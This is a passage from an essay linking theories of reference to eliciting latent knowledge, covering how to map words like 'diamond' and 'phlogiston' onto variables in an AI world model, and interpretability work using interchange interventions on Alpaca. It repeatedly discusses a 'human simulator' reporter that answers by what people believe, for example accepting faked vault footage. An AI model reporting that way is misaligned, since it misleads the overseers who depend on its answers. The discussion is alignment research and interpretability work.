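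Carbon has at least as good a claim to be a natural kind as diamond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* treats chemical elements as the best examples of natural kinds, and lists diamond and graphite as two forms of one element. A translator can rule out "any form of carbon" as the meaning of "diamond" if its records include graphite that people refused to call diamond. But no stone from before 1950 could help the translator decide whether the word covers all cubic crystals of carbon or only those formed in nature. If the translator looks for whatever explains the stones' hardness and brilliance, the cubic crystal is the better candidate, since natural origin explains neither. The Federal Trade Commission also chose the cubic crystal in 2018, although LaPorte could point out that the agency chose natural origin for rubies.

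The disjunction problem takes the form of a variable for "diamond or convincing fake". Like the appearance variable for water, it represents a fact about the object, not anyone's opinion of it. A developer who checked only that a reporter did not depend on people's beliefs could therefore still end up with one that accepts glass as diamond.

Some philosophers have tried to exclude unwanted causes using only facts about causation, without relying on what speakers mean. They mostly wrote about symbols in the mind, but a translator could apply their proposals to a public word or a variable inside an AI.

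### Counting only the lessons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes Fred Dretske's answer, which is to count only the causes at work during a learning period. A teacher trains a pupil, in good light and without distractions, to tell real horses from other things, such as stuffed horses, until some internal state responds to horses. That state then has the function of indicating horses, so if a cow triggers it later, the pupil has made a mistake.

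To use this for "diamond", an AI would have to find the lessons in its model of human history, work out when each one ended, and trace only the uses during them. Fodor objected that people have no clear end to learning, since children use a word both rightly and wrongly for a long time before settling on one use. The objection matters less for a variable inside a network, because developers know when they stopped training the network.

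His other objection is harder to answer. Suppose a cow fools the pupil the night after the lessons end. The same cow would have fooled the pupil a night earlier, during the lessons, so the lessons fit "horse or cow on a dark night" as well as they fit "horse". Dretske can't reply that the teacher meant horses, because he wanted to explain meaning without presupposing it. Teaching only in good light has merely turned the disjunction problem into a qua problem, since both candidate meanings fit every sample used in the lessons.

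Jayabahu's 2026 experiment found a case of this in a language model. A probe he trained only on conversations with an ally looked like a truth detector, but it responded to statements that were either true and said to an ally or false and said to a rival. The training labels contained no errors, and nothing in the training data distinguished truth from this other property.

Unlike Dretske, developers can use the teacher's intentions and tell the AI that fakes don't count. But this helps only with fakes they think of or can cover with a general description of what makes something a fake.

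Jesse Prinz later borrowed from Dretske's idea. According to Artiga (2012), Prinz holds that a concept refers to a kind of thing only if it varies reliably with that kind and was originally caused by it. XYZ never caused anyone on Earth to acquire the concept of water, so the concept does not cover XYZ. The same condition would exclude fake diamonds from the concept of diamond if the stones from which people first acquired it were genuine. But the European concept of jade would again cover only jadeite.

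### Causes that depend on other causes

Fodor's own solution is that some causes depend on others. Cows on dark nights make people say "horse" only because horses do. If horses stopped having this effect, cows would stop as well, but if cows stopped (because of better street lighting, for instance), horses would go on having it. According to his theory of asymmetric dependence, a symbol means *X* if three conditions hold:

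1. It is a law that *X*s cause the symbol.
2. If anything else causes the symbol, it does so only because *X*s do, and *X*s would still cause the symbol if the other thing did not.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, so it isn't a matter of which connection came first.

An AI could test this by intervening on its own model. It would break the connection between diamonds and the word "diamond" and see whether fakes still made people say it, then break the connection for fakes and see whether diamonds still did. But there are many ways to break a connection, and the result depends on which one the AI chooses. If people had used "diamond" for something else, neither diamonds nor glass copies would make them say it, as the theory requires. But if every real diamond had been cloudy and grey, people might well have gone on saying "diamond" when they saw clear, sparkling glass.

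Putnam raised the same difficulty in a later lecture, *A Theory of Reference*. Pictures of cats make people say "cat", and Fodor needs this effect to depend on real cats making people say it, but not the other way round. Putnam asks what the world would most likely be like if the pictures had no such effect. Perhaps most people would not know what cats look like, in which case real cats wouldn't make them say "cat" either. Putnam suggests a possible reply for Fodor, that cats need only *sometimes* cause the word and a few biologists would still recognise them. But choosing to consider only worlds in which the word has changed its reference already uses the notion that Fodor set out to explain.

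Jade is the standard counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a time when nobody could tell jadeite from nephrite. If jadeite had not made people say "jade", nephrite would not have done so either, and vice versa. Each mineral's connection to the word depends on the other's, so the word could mean neither mineral. It could not mean jade in general either, because breaking the connection for either mineral would also break the general one.

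Perfect fakes create the same symmetry, which is a problem because they are the cases where a translator most needs help. One possible reply is that people could use better instruments. With a cheap tester, a jeweller would stop calling glass "diamond" but still call diamonds "diamond", so the dependence would run one way after all. That is a reasonable way to set up the AI's intervention. But jewellers adopt a tester because they already regard what it detects as diamond, so whoever chooses the instrument has already decided what "diamond" refers to.

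### The most efficient cause

Rupert proposes a rule that needs no imaginary worlds. A symbol stands for the natural kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. To measure this, he counts the occasions on which members of a kind *K* caused a person to use any mental symbol at all, and asks on what fraction of them the person used the symbol *t*:

success rate of *K* for *t* = (occasions on which a *K* caused *t*) / (occasions on which a *K* caused any symbol).

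Seeing a horse brings "horse" to mind almost every time, so the success rate of horses for "horse" is probably above 99%. Seeing a cow nearly always brings "cow" to mind, so the success rate of cows for "horse" is tiny. It doesn't matter that perhaps only 5% of someone's thoughts of "horse" come from seeing horses, with most coming from conversation or other thoughts.

This is the easiest of the three proposals to compute. An AI would use the encounters in its model of history to calculate one fraction for each kind of thing. Suppose people encountered 1,000 diamonds and called 980 of them "diamond", and encountered 50 convincing fakes and called 45 of them "diamond". The success rates are 98% for diamonds and 90% for convincing fakes. The rate for "diamond or convincing fake" is 1,025 out of 1,050, or 97.6%. A combined category can't have a higher rate than its best member, because its rate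 is a weighted average of its members' rates. The rule therefore excludes "diamond or convincing fake" whenever people recognise diamonds more reliably than they fall for fakes.

The same arithmetic can also make a term's meaning too narrow. The rate for diamonds is an average over all the varieties of diamond, so unless every variety has the same rate, some variety must have a higher rate than diamonds as a whole. If people recognise cut stones more easily than rough ones, "diamond" would refer only to cut stones. Rupert's restriction to natural kinds rules this out, since cutting a stone doesn't change its kind. The restriction helps less when one natural kind contains another. If Siberian tigers were slightly easier to recognise than other tigers, the rule would make "tiger" refer only to Siberian tigers, which is the qua problem again.

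Something of the wrong kind can also be the most reliable cause of a thought or word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" may bring pigs to a child's mind more reliably than real pigs do, especially if the child has rarely met one. The rule would then give the child's concept of a pig the wrong content. Similarly, moissanite could prompt a novice to say "diamond" more reliably than diamonds do. It bends light more than diamond does, so the novice might call every piece of moissanite "diamond" while failing to recognise rough diamonds.

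Rupert can reply that his rule applies only when a person has no intentions that fix what the symbol stands for. He expects this to happen mainly early in development, as with an infant's concept of an object. The rule therefore doesn't cover a jeweller who intends to name a particular mineral. This protects the theory, but it also means the theory explains little about the public word "diamond".

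Rupert's measure may be more useful for naming the internal features of networks, which involve no such intentions. Researchers often name a feature after the inputs that activate it most strongly. If those are all pictures of diamonds, they might name it "diamond" even though it responds to any sparkling stone. Rupert's measure instead compares how reliably each kind of thing activates the feature. If moissanite and cut glass activate it as reliably as diamonds do, "diamond" is too narrow a name, but researchers can discover this only by testing those materials too.

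### Whether a word has a boundary beyond its samples

All of these proposals assume that there is a right answer. An argument from 2022 casts doubt on this assumption, based on what would follow if a machine could always find that answer.

The proponents consider a question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" and a set of easy cases that people can answer perfectly. They define an automated ontology identifier as a method that takes labelled easy cases and a suitable predictor and returns a reporter. The reporter must never answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no", and it must answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

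Such a reporter's new "yes" answers are always correct, so developers can add them to the training data and run the method again. As long as they can keep finding predictors that have computed something relevant, nothing prevents them from repeating this until they cover every case. A small set of easy labels would then yield correct answers about situations nobody has imagined.

The proponents did not show that the process would get that far, and they found no formal contradiction in the idea. They object that the method would need information that is not in its data. They imagine surgery that turns a pet dog into its mirror image. The dog seems healthy, but its body can no longer use any food on Earth, and it starves. The same change to a diamond would leave it a diamond. They argue that a machine could tell the harmless change from the fatal one only if it had information about what people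 value in dogs and in diamonds, and that labels on easy factual questions do not contain this information. Stopping before the unfamiliar cases would require the same information, because the machine would have to recognise where to stop.

Critics questioned the assumption that "diamond" has a true boundary covering every possible case. The proponents defended it by asking how any method could guarantee safety if there were no fact of the matter. One critic replied that this takes for granted the hardest part of the problem, extending people's intuitions about diamonds to every case. If someone takes a diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it, there may be no fact about whether the original is still in the vault. A reporter could answer "ambiguous", and an AI that plans actions could choose ones that lead to a clear "yes". Another critic noted that many cases have a definite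 answer that people just can't see, and that these matter most in the SmartVault.

The critics have the stronger argument, at least for diamonds. A diamond's crystal structure is the same as its mirror image, so the reversed stone is still diamond by the natural-kind standard, regardless of anyone's values. The proponents' point is stronger for "healthy", because we can use physics to predict that the dog will starve, but not to decide whether "healthy" covers an animal with sound organs and nothing it can eat.

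If LaPorte is right about jade, the Chinese word had no boundary between nephrite and jadeite until people drew one. An AI asked about the first piece of jadeite to reach China should have said it was a new mineral, similar to jade in toughness and texture but different in composition, and let the craftsmen decide whether to call it jade. But it would be wrong for the AI to leave open whether a glass copy in the vault is a diamond. People who call the copy a diamond would take back the word as soon as they learned it was glass, just as the person who called out "horse" would on walking up to the cow.

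## Madagascar, phlogiston and theories that combine causes with descriptions

Someone who learns that a stone is glass stops calling it a diamond. But if a whole community misapplies a word and never corrects the mistake, the word can come to refer to something new. "Madagascar" came from a name for part of the African mainland and now names the island, although nobody decided on the change. In 1973 the philosopher Gareth Evans used this case to argue that Kripke's picture of reference was incomplete.

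### How an island got a mainland name

Evans took the story from a Victorian book on place names, which says Marco Polo misunderstood a report from Malay or Arab sailors. In Michaelson's simplified version, sailors use "Madagascar" only for a stretch of the mainland. Polo hears the name, intends to use it as they do, and passes it on in his *Travels* along with his mistaken belief that the place is an island. European mapmakers then draw a large island off the east coast and label it "Madagascar". Around 1500, a storm drives the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias to a large island, which he calls "Madagascar" after checking his map. (The real Dias called it Saint Lawrence, and the name on the maps came into use later.) In *Madagascar revisited* (2014), the philosopher John Burgess dates the decisive change to the sixteenth century.

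Everyone in this chain meant to use the name as their source did, which is all Kripke requires of someone who borrows a name. So on the simple causal theory, a person who says today that Madagascar is an island says something false about the mainland. A translator that traced the name back to its first use would also wrongly take it to refer to the mainland, and if asked whether a ship had reached Madagascar, it would check the mainland coast instead of the island's.

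Evans thought that Kripke had put the causal link in the wrong place. Kripke traced it from the naming of a thing to later uses of the name, while Evans traced it from the thing itself to the information that speakers associate with the name. On his view, the name refers to the dominant source of that information. Most of the information that people now associate with "Madagascar" comes from the island, so the name refers to the island.

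Evans's theory differs from the description theory in what it requires of a name's referent. The University of Washington lecture notes *Evans* stress that the source has to cause the information people associate with the name but need not fit it. In Kripke's invented story, what people believe about "Gödel" fits Schmidt, but they believe it because of what Gödel did, so the name still refers to Gödel.

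Evans gives an example in which a name could either pass to a new person or stay with the original one. A youth nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his town. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the old people wrongly take him for Turnip. The young people pick up the name from them, and eventually the old people die. If the old people passed on little about the original Turnip, most of what the young people associate with the name comes from the hermit, and it becomes his name. If they passed on many stories about the youth, he may remain the dominant source, in which case the young people are mistaken in thinking that the hermit is Turnip.

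Yang (2017), in *On Causal Theories of Proper Names*, objects that the dominant source of people's beliefs about a name's bearer can be something the name doesn't refer to. Suppose a reclusive writer invents the life of an author he calls "J. D. Salinger", not knowing that a real one exists, and a dishonest publisher sells the book as a true biography. If most of what the public believes about Salinger comes from this book, Evans's account seems to imply that the name refers to the recluse. A translator would often meet this problem. For example, much of what people believe about diamonds comes from advertisers and novelists, but "diamond" doesn't refer to them.

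Evans's account also has an odd result for forgetful speakers. In one of his examples, a man in a pub overhears people discussing Louis XIII and asks, "What did Louis do then?" He is asking about the king, but if he later forgets the conversation and wonders whether Louis was a basketball player, Evans sees little point in saying that he means one French king rather than another. Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, replies that the man still refers to the person the others were discussing but doesn't know who that is. Sainsbury's answer suits translation better, because people often ask questions about things they only half remember.

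### Counting the groundings

Devitt's answer relies on his view that people ground a name many times. Sailors on the island repeatedly grounded "Madagascar" in it, until those groundings outweighed the older ones in the mainland. Unlike Evans's account, Devitt's handles the Salinger case easily, because people who met the real Salinger grounded the name in him and nobody grounded it in the recluse.

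Yang credits Polo with the first grounding of "Madagascar" in the island. Michaelson points out that this can't be right on Devitt's account, because Polo never saw the island and had no other way of thinking about it.

Devitt's account doesn't settle when the name came to refer to the island. Suppose people applied it to the mainland 200 times and then stopped, after which sailors applied it to the island ten times a year. If all groundings count equally, the island's total matches the mainland's after 20 years. If each grounding loses half its weight every ten years, the island's total passes the mainland's after about 13. Michaelson calls this a voting scheme and complains that nobody knows how to set the weights. He also dislikes the implication that Dias's crew, months after landing, would still have been making false statements about the mainland. He proposes instead that events after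 an utterance help determine what it referred to.

These theories don't say how much weight to give causes and descriptions, but this matters to a translator only while a word's reference is changing. Nobody today uses "Madagascar" for the mainland, so any sensible weighting selects the island.

### A word with a history and no referent

Eighteenth-century chemists believed that everything that burns contains a substance called phlogiston, which escapes during burning. There is no such substance, and burning things instead take up oxygen from the air. Yet the word has an unbroken history of use, and the people who introduced it were observing real fires.

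"Oxygen" is a bad translation of "phlogiston", but it is the one we get if "phlogiston" refers to whatever causes burning. It would also make the chemists who believed in phlogiston right that it exists. In 1774 Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected oxygen, which he judged five or six times better than ordinary air for breathing and burning. He thought the gas fed flames so well because it contained no phlogiston and could absorb a great deal, so he named it "dephlogisticated air". Under this translation, his name for oxygen would mean "air without oxygen".

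The planet Vulcan is a similar case. Leverrier, the astronomer who predicted Neptune, later proposed another planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers called it Vulcan. Einstein's theory of gravity explains the oddity without an extra planet, but nobody concludes that "Vulcan" names the curvature of space and time near the Sun.

Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, discusses how Putnam tried to distinguish such cases from ordinary error. Under Putnam's principle of the benefit of the doubt, a word can refer despite a false description if its users would accept a reasonable correction. Niels Bohr's early description of the electron was false, but he would have accepted a better one, and later did, so he was already referring to electrons. Putnam thought that correcting the description of phlogiston to fit oxygen would be unreasonable.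 Hao objects that Putnam gave no test for which corrections are reasonable.

### Priestley's two ways of using one expression

"Dephlogisticated air" is harder to classify than "phlogiston", because it contains a word that refers to nothing, yet Priestley used it for a real gas he had collected. The philosopher Philip Kitcher concluded that what the expression refers to varies from one use to another. When Priestley reported that a candle burned brightly in dephlogisticated air, he meant the gas he had collected, so he referred to oxygen and his report was true. When he meant whatever fits the description "air with the phlogiston removed", he referred to nothing.

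Hao explains the difference with an example from the philosopher Keith Donnellan. A party guest sees a man holding a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" Even if the glass contains water, the guest has asked about that man. The chairman of a teetotallers' union hears that someone at the annual party is drinking a martini and asks the same question with nobody particular in mind. If no one is drinking a martini, he has asked about no one. Priestley spoke like the guest when he described his experiments, and like the chairman before he had isolated the gas. Some of his later uses of the term may fall between the two, because his intentions were not always clear.

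A translator therefore needs more than a dictionary with one entry per word. It has to match some expressions to variables one use at a time, depending on whether the speaker had a sample in mind or only a description.

Surveys suggest that ordinary speakers are also flexible. In two experiments, Genone and Lombrozo (2012) found that both causal origins and associated descriptions affected what people took concepts of kinds to refer to. The same individuals relied on both, so the results did not come from combining one group that used only causes with another that used only descriptions. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016) told people about the catoblepas, a monster whose descriptions came from sightings of wildebeest. People were more willing to agree that catoblepas are wildebeest than that catoblepas exist. The researchers concluded that words for kinds are ambiguous, with some uses referring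 by causal history and others by description.

These results support Kitcher's view only weakly, because the wording of the questions may have produced some of the apparent ambiguity, as it seems to have in Devitt and Porter's tests about the same animal.

### What hybrid theories require

Hybrid theories, on which causes and descriptions fix reference together, differ mainly in what the description has to contain.

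Devitt and Kim Sterelny require a person who grounds a name to perceive the thing and think of it under a correct general category. People who borrow the name don't need a correct category. Yang gives the example of a man who passes what he takes to be a black cat every evening and names it "Trump". It is really a flowerpot, so the name refers to nothing. Yang admits that the theory doesn't specify how general the category should be. If the "cat" were a raccoon, the name would probably still refer to it, which suggests that "animal" is enough.

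Kyle Stanford and Kitcher proposed a more exact condition for words for natural kinds, which Schloeder, in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, sets out. People associate such a word with samples, with foils (things they contrast with the samples), and with a list of properties φ₁, …, φₙ. Every sample has all the properties, and every foil lacks at least one. The word then refers to everything with an inner constitution *K* such that:

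- *K* is part of the total cause of each property φⱼ in each sample, and
- no foil has *K*.

For "diamond", the samples are stones from mines, the foils include glass and graphite, and the properties are hardness and brilliance. *K* can be the rigid network of carbon atoms, because it helps to cause both properties in every sample and neither glass nor graphite has it. Carbon alone can't be *K*, because graphite also contains carbon. The light in the jeweller's shop helps to cause the brilliance too, but it can't be *K* because it isn't part of the stone's inner constitution.

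The procedure for finding diamond under new physics was already close to this theory. It used both accepted and rejected stones, and it relied on people to choose hardness and brilliance as the features to explain. So the natural-kind standard already had a descriptive part, which Stanford and Kitcher make explicit.

If the samples have no suitable constitution in common, the word fails to refer. This gives the right answer for many empty words but may be too strict for "jade". Jadeite and nephrite differ in composition and crystal structure, so on a literal reading "jade" would refer to nothing.

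Causal descriptivism, which Frederick Kroon and David Lewis defended, puts the causal requirement inside the speaker's description. For "phlogiston" the description might be "the substance whose escape makes things burn". No substance fits that description, so the word refers to nothing. Devitt objects that speakers rarely know which causal relation fixes reference. This objection has less force for terms like "phlogiston" than for names like "Cicero", because chemists have theories about the effects of the things they postulate.

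### How much description is enough

Stathis Psillos gave a compact formula for theoretical terms, the words scientists introduce for things they can't observe directly. Hao starts from it:

*t* refers to *x* ⇔ *x* causes phenomena φ, and *D*(*x*),

where *D* describes how *x* causes them. Psillos recognised that the size of *D* is a serious problem. If *D* is too thin, "phlogiston" refers to oxygen again. If it is too rich, "electron" becomes empty too, because early physicists thought that an electron always has a definite position and momentum, and quantum mechanics shows that it does not.

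Hao solves this by including the conditions of the experiment in *D*. A cloud chamber, which shows the tracks of charged particles, is far too coarse for quantum uncertainty to matter. Within its limits, physicists can correctly describe an electron as having a definite position and momentum. They know how they built the chamber, even if they don't know where their theory will fail, and people can still detect electrons by building one the same way.

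This does not rescue phlogiston, even though a burning log appears to give something off. According to Hao, the physicists' description is true of electrons if one ignores effects too small to matter in the chamber. But no choice of conditions makes it true that a substance in the log causes burning by leaving it. Judging which effects are too small to matter usually requires a later and better theory, which an AI that knows more physics than its users would have.

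The description doesn't become part of the word's meaning. Physicists introduced "beta particle" for something that certain radioactive atoms emit, and later found that beta particles are electrons. On Hao's account, the two terms had the same referent from the start. Conversely, Wolfgang Pauli and James Chadwick both used "neutron" in the early 1930s, but Pauli's description picked out what physicists now call the neutrino. A translator that matched words by spelling would confuse the two particles.

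### Fixing reference without descriptions

Some philosophers think that causes alone can determine what a word refers to, at least for kinds people can see. Reinikainen's 2024 defence of this view, which Schloeder discusses, relies on "super-explanatory" properties, which explain most of a kind's other features and why they occur together. When someone points at a cat and says "cat", the word refers to the property that explains the vast majority of the features the speaker can readily perceive. The animal's cat genes and ancestry explain its whiskers, its hunting and its shape. Being a mammal explains only a few of these, so "cat" doesn't mean mammal. To ground "animal" in the same way, a speaker would have to point at many different species.

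A speaker needs no true belief about what sort of thing a cat is to refer to cats. If cats turned out to be demons, "cat" would refer to that kind of demon. Kripke reaches the same conclusion, whereas a hybrid theory that required the description "animal" would then imply that there were no cats.

Reinikainen's rule has trouble with narrower kinds. If the cat is a Siamese, being a Siamese explains its blue eyes and dark ears as well as its whiskers, so the rule seems to make the word refer to the breed rather than the species. Pointing at cats of several breeds would correct this, but then the choice of samples helps settle which kind the word refers to, a role that hybrid theorists give to descriptions. Reinikainen also admits that the rule doesn't explain why the word refers to cats and not to brief stages in their lives.

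The two approaches disagree about when some terms fail to refer. Reinikainen holds that "witch" is empty because nothing in the accused people themselves made them a distinct kind, not because the beliefs about them were false. In another philosopher's example, ornithologists name a new bird the "Key sparrow", but what they saw were robots planted by a hoaxer. Reinikainen thinks the name refers to the robots, since a common design explains their features. On a hybrid theory that requires a bird, it refers to nothing. The hybrid answer is safer for a reporter, because a birdwatcher who asked whether there were Key sparrows on a beach would be badly misled if the reporter said "yes" after finding the robots.

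Schloeder rejects the assumption, shared by both approaches, that a successful naming settles every later case. Friedrich Waismann imagined a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Schloeder agrees with him that the earlier meaning of "gold" may not determine whether this substance is gold, and argues that the discovery of isotopes raised the same kind of question in real chemistry. If Schloeder is right, neither approach will remove borderline cases like lonsdaleite, a hexagonal form of carbon.

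### A translation test for "diamond"

A hybrid theory can serve as a test for variables in an AI's world model. A variable is the right translation of "diamond" if what it represents meets two conditions:

1. Causal condition: it was a regular cause of people's applying the word to things in front of them.
2. Descriptive condition: it is the inner constitution of a stone, and it makes the stone hard and brilliant.

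If nothing in the model meets both conditions, the translator should conclude that the word has no referent. For "phlogiston", the descriptive condition would be that the referent is a substance contained in fuel and released when the fuel burns.

| Word | Candidate | Causal condition | Descriptive condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Rigid network of carbon atoms | Met | Met | Accept |
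| Diamond | Constitution of a glass copy | Not met | Not met | Reject |
| Diamond | Constitution of moissanite | Not met | Met | Reject |
| Diamond | What people believe about the stone | Met | Not met | Reject |
| Phlogiston | Oxygen | Met | Not met | Reject, so no referent |

Glass copies have sometimes fooled people, but "diamond" doesn't refer to glass, because glass was not a regular cause of the word's use and is too soft to fit the description. Moissanite is hard and brilliant, so it does fit the description, but people were using the word to name a different mineral. The causal condition is therefore necessary to exclude moissanite.

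The descriptive condition excludes the human-belief variable, which counting causes won't do. Almost every time someone has called a stone a diamond, that person believed it was one, and the belief helped to cause the remark. The belief may therefore be a more regular cause than the mineral, but the descriptive condition excludes it because it is not the inner constitution of a stone. When a thief fakes the footage, a reporter that passes this test answers "no" because it uses the variable for the carbon network.

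The descriptive condition also allows a word to refer to nothing. Without it, a reporter asked whether a jar contains phlogiston would look for oxygen. It would answer "yes" for a jar of oxygen, the very gas that Priestley thought contained no phlogiston. Even a plain "no" could mislead by suggesting that another jar might contain some. A good reporter would explain that phlogiston doesn't exist and that burning takes oxygen from the air.

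An overly demanding description would bring back the faults of the description theory. Suppose the description required a stone to be solid, and people took "solid" to mean that matter fills all the space inside. No stone is solid in that sense, so the test would find no referent for "diamond", and the reporter would say that diamonds do not exist. Hao's method suggests describing what happens in stated circumstances instead. For example, a diamond resists a fingertip and scratches glass, regardless of what physicists discover about the space between its atoms.

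### Translating the descriptions

The translator also has to find variables for "stone", "hard" and "brilliant" before it can apply the test. If each of those words needs a description too, the translator can never start. Reinikainen uses this regress to argue against hybrid theories, and adds that children learn "dog" before "animal", so people don't seem to need the broader category first.

A translator could try to match all the words at once by choosing the set of variables that makes the most descriptions true, but a human simulator does well by that measure. Suppose it translates "diamond" as "what people believe to be a diamond", "hard" as "what people believe to be hard", and so on for every word. "Diamonds are hard" then means that people believe that the things they take for diamonds are hard, which is true. The human-belief variable now meets the descriptive condition, which it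 failed in the table only because "stone" and "hard" already stood for features of the stone.

Reinikainen's approach offers a way to start without descriptions. The translator would look for whatever explains the features of the samples, such as the groove a stone leaves in a glass plate. The stone's carbon network helps explain the groove, whereas nobody's beliefs do. Once a few words were translated this way, they could be used in descriptions to translate others. But developers would have to tell the AI to explain the grooves rather than the labels, and they would still need to locate the stones and plates in its model.

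Instruments make this easier, because their readings reach the AI as data. People who guess a stone's hardness before a machine tests it will sometimes be wrong. When they are, the stone's real hardness predicts the reading and the believed hardness does not, so developers can tell the two variables apart. But the vault's owner also needs the reporter to understand "owner" and "stolen", and no machine gives a reading for either.

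## A price-judging language model and causal abstraction

The translation test requires finding variables inside an AI, but a neural network holds only long lists of unlabeled numbers. Researchers have developed a way to search those numbers for the variables of a simple program that people wrote in advance. They first used it on a large general-purpose language model in 2023, to find out how the model judged prices.

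### Four ways to judge a price

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied Alpaca, a now outdated language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it a price range and an amount, and told it to answer "yes" only if the amount fell within the range. For a range of $1.30 to $8.55 and an amount of $3.50, the right answer is "yes". Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

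A program could do this task in several ways, and Wu and colleagues wrote down four:

- One boundary: check whether the amount is above the lower limit, then use the result along with the rest of the question.
- Two boundaries: check the amount against each limit separately, and answer "yes" if it passes both checks.
- Midpoint: find the middle of the range, and answer "yes" if the amount is no more than half the range's width away from it.
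- Whole range: store the two limits as a single item, then compare the amount with it.

All four programs give the right answer every time, so we can't tell from Alpaca's answers which of them it resembles inside. Developers likewise can't tell a direct translator from a human simulator by checking their answers, because the two agree on every question that people can check.

### Swapping one step of a calculation

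A structural causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each one that computes its value from other variables. A program that adds three numbers, starting with the first two, has inputs *a*, *b* and *c* and two rules:

*s* = *a* + *b*
*o* = *s* + *c*

An intervention replaces a rule with a fixed value. If someone sets *s* to 20 while the inputs are (1, 2, 3), the output *o* is 23, because *s* no longer depends on *a* and *b*.

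An interchange intervention takes the fixed value from a second run of the same program. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example with a base input of (1, 2, 3) and a source input of (4, 5, 6). In the source run, *s* is 4 + 5 = 9. Putting that 9 into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12, instead of the usual 6.

Researchers then do the same to a network that adds three numbers. They pick the part of the network that they think holds *s*, record its activity on (4, 5, 6), and copy that activity into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the network outputs 12, its output matches the program's.

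One such result proves little, and this pair of inputs is an unlucky choice. Each source number is exactly 3 more than the matching base number, so the output would be 12 whichever pair the network had added first. A less regular source, such as (3, 6, 10), separates the possibilities:

| What the copied part holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (3, 6, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 12 |
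| *b* + *c* | 12 | 17 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

These are real alternatives. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares programs that add different pairs first as explanations of GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training on sums of three numbers. Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

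accuracy = (swaps after which the network and the program give the same output) / (swaps tried).

They also need to know which part of the network to copy. A variable rarely corresponds to a single neuron, so they use an alignment map, a reversible function φ that re-expresses the numbers *h* in one layer of the network as a new list of the same length. They swap the first *k* numbers of the new list and convert the result back:

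*h*_new = φ⁻¹(first *k* numbers of φ(*h*_source), remaining numbers of φ(*h*_base)).

Wu and colleagues allowed only rotations as alignment maps. Rotating the axes of a graph gives every point new coordinates but doesn't change the distances between points. They adjusted the rotation gradually until swaps in the network had the effects that the program predicts. Each layer of Alpaca has 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the rotation has about 16.8 million adjustable entries.

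### When one model abstracts another

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out the general condition behind this method, which they credit to Rubenstein and colleagues in 2017. Let *L* be a detailed model, such as a network, and *H* a simple one, such as a program. A map τ translates states of *L* into states of *H*, and a map ω translates interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*. The condition is that for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

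τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(ᵢ)),

where Run gives the values of all the variables once the intervention is in place. In other words, one can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the program, and the answer is the same.

Beckers and Halpern added a stricter condition in 2019. In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the simple model has its own group of variables in the detailed one, and no two groups overlap. Trained networks rarely satisfy this neuron by neuron, so Geiger and colleagues let researchers apply a reversible map first and then look for separate groups. The interchange accuracy measures causal abstraction in this sense. A score of 100% on every possible swap would mean that the program summarises the network correctly under all of them.

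### What the swaps showed in Alpaca

Suppose the base question has a range of $3 to $8 and an amount of $2. The amount is below the lower limit, so the answer is "no". In the source question, the range is $1 to $5 and the amount is $4, which is above the lower limit. If Alpaca has a variable for "above the lower limit", copying its value from the source should change the base answer to "yes", because $2 is already below the upper limit of $8.

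Wu and colleagues searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers for each program's variables. To see how well a meaningless map would do, they also tried random rotations:

| Program | Best interchange accuracy | Typical accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| One boundary | 90% | 50% |
| Two boundaries | 86% | 50% |
| Midpoint | 70% | 60% |
| Whole range | 72% | 60% |

The one-boundary and two-boundary programs clearly fit better. They are compatible, since the first is a coarser description of the second.

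The variables also carried over to new questions. A rotation the researchers fitted only on the range $5.49 to $8.49 scored 94% there and 95% on the range $2.51 to $5.51. Accuracy was 83% both when they put irrelevant text before the question and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". As a control, they ran the search on a network of the same design with random weights. There the search reached up to 69%, about the score from always predicting the most common answer, and fell to 0% on all of these further checks.

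This is good evidence that Alpaca compared the amount with the limits. But Wu and colleagues point out that they could test only the programs they had thought of. A network might use an algorithm that no one has imagined, and in the hardest cases of eliciting latent knowledge, it probably would.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Rotations are a narrow class of maps, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when researchers allow any reversible map. They proved that any algorithm is then an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

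1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
2. No layer of the network loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output.
4. The algorithm's steps fit into the order of the network's layers.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The second and third assumptions matter most. Because every input produces a different pattern in the layer, a flexible enough map can treat each pattern separately. For every combination of swapped and unswapped parts, it can convert the result into some pattern that produces the output the algorithm requires. In the addition example, the map would in effect look up (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) and choose a pattern that makes the network output 12. The arithmetic would then be in the map, and the network might never have computed *a* + *b*.

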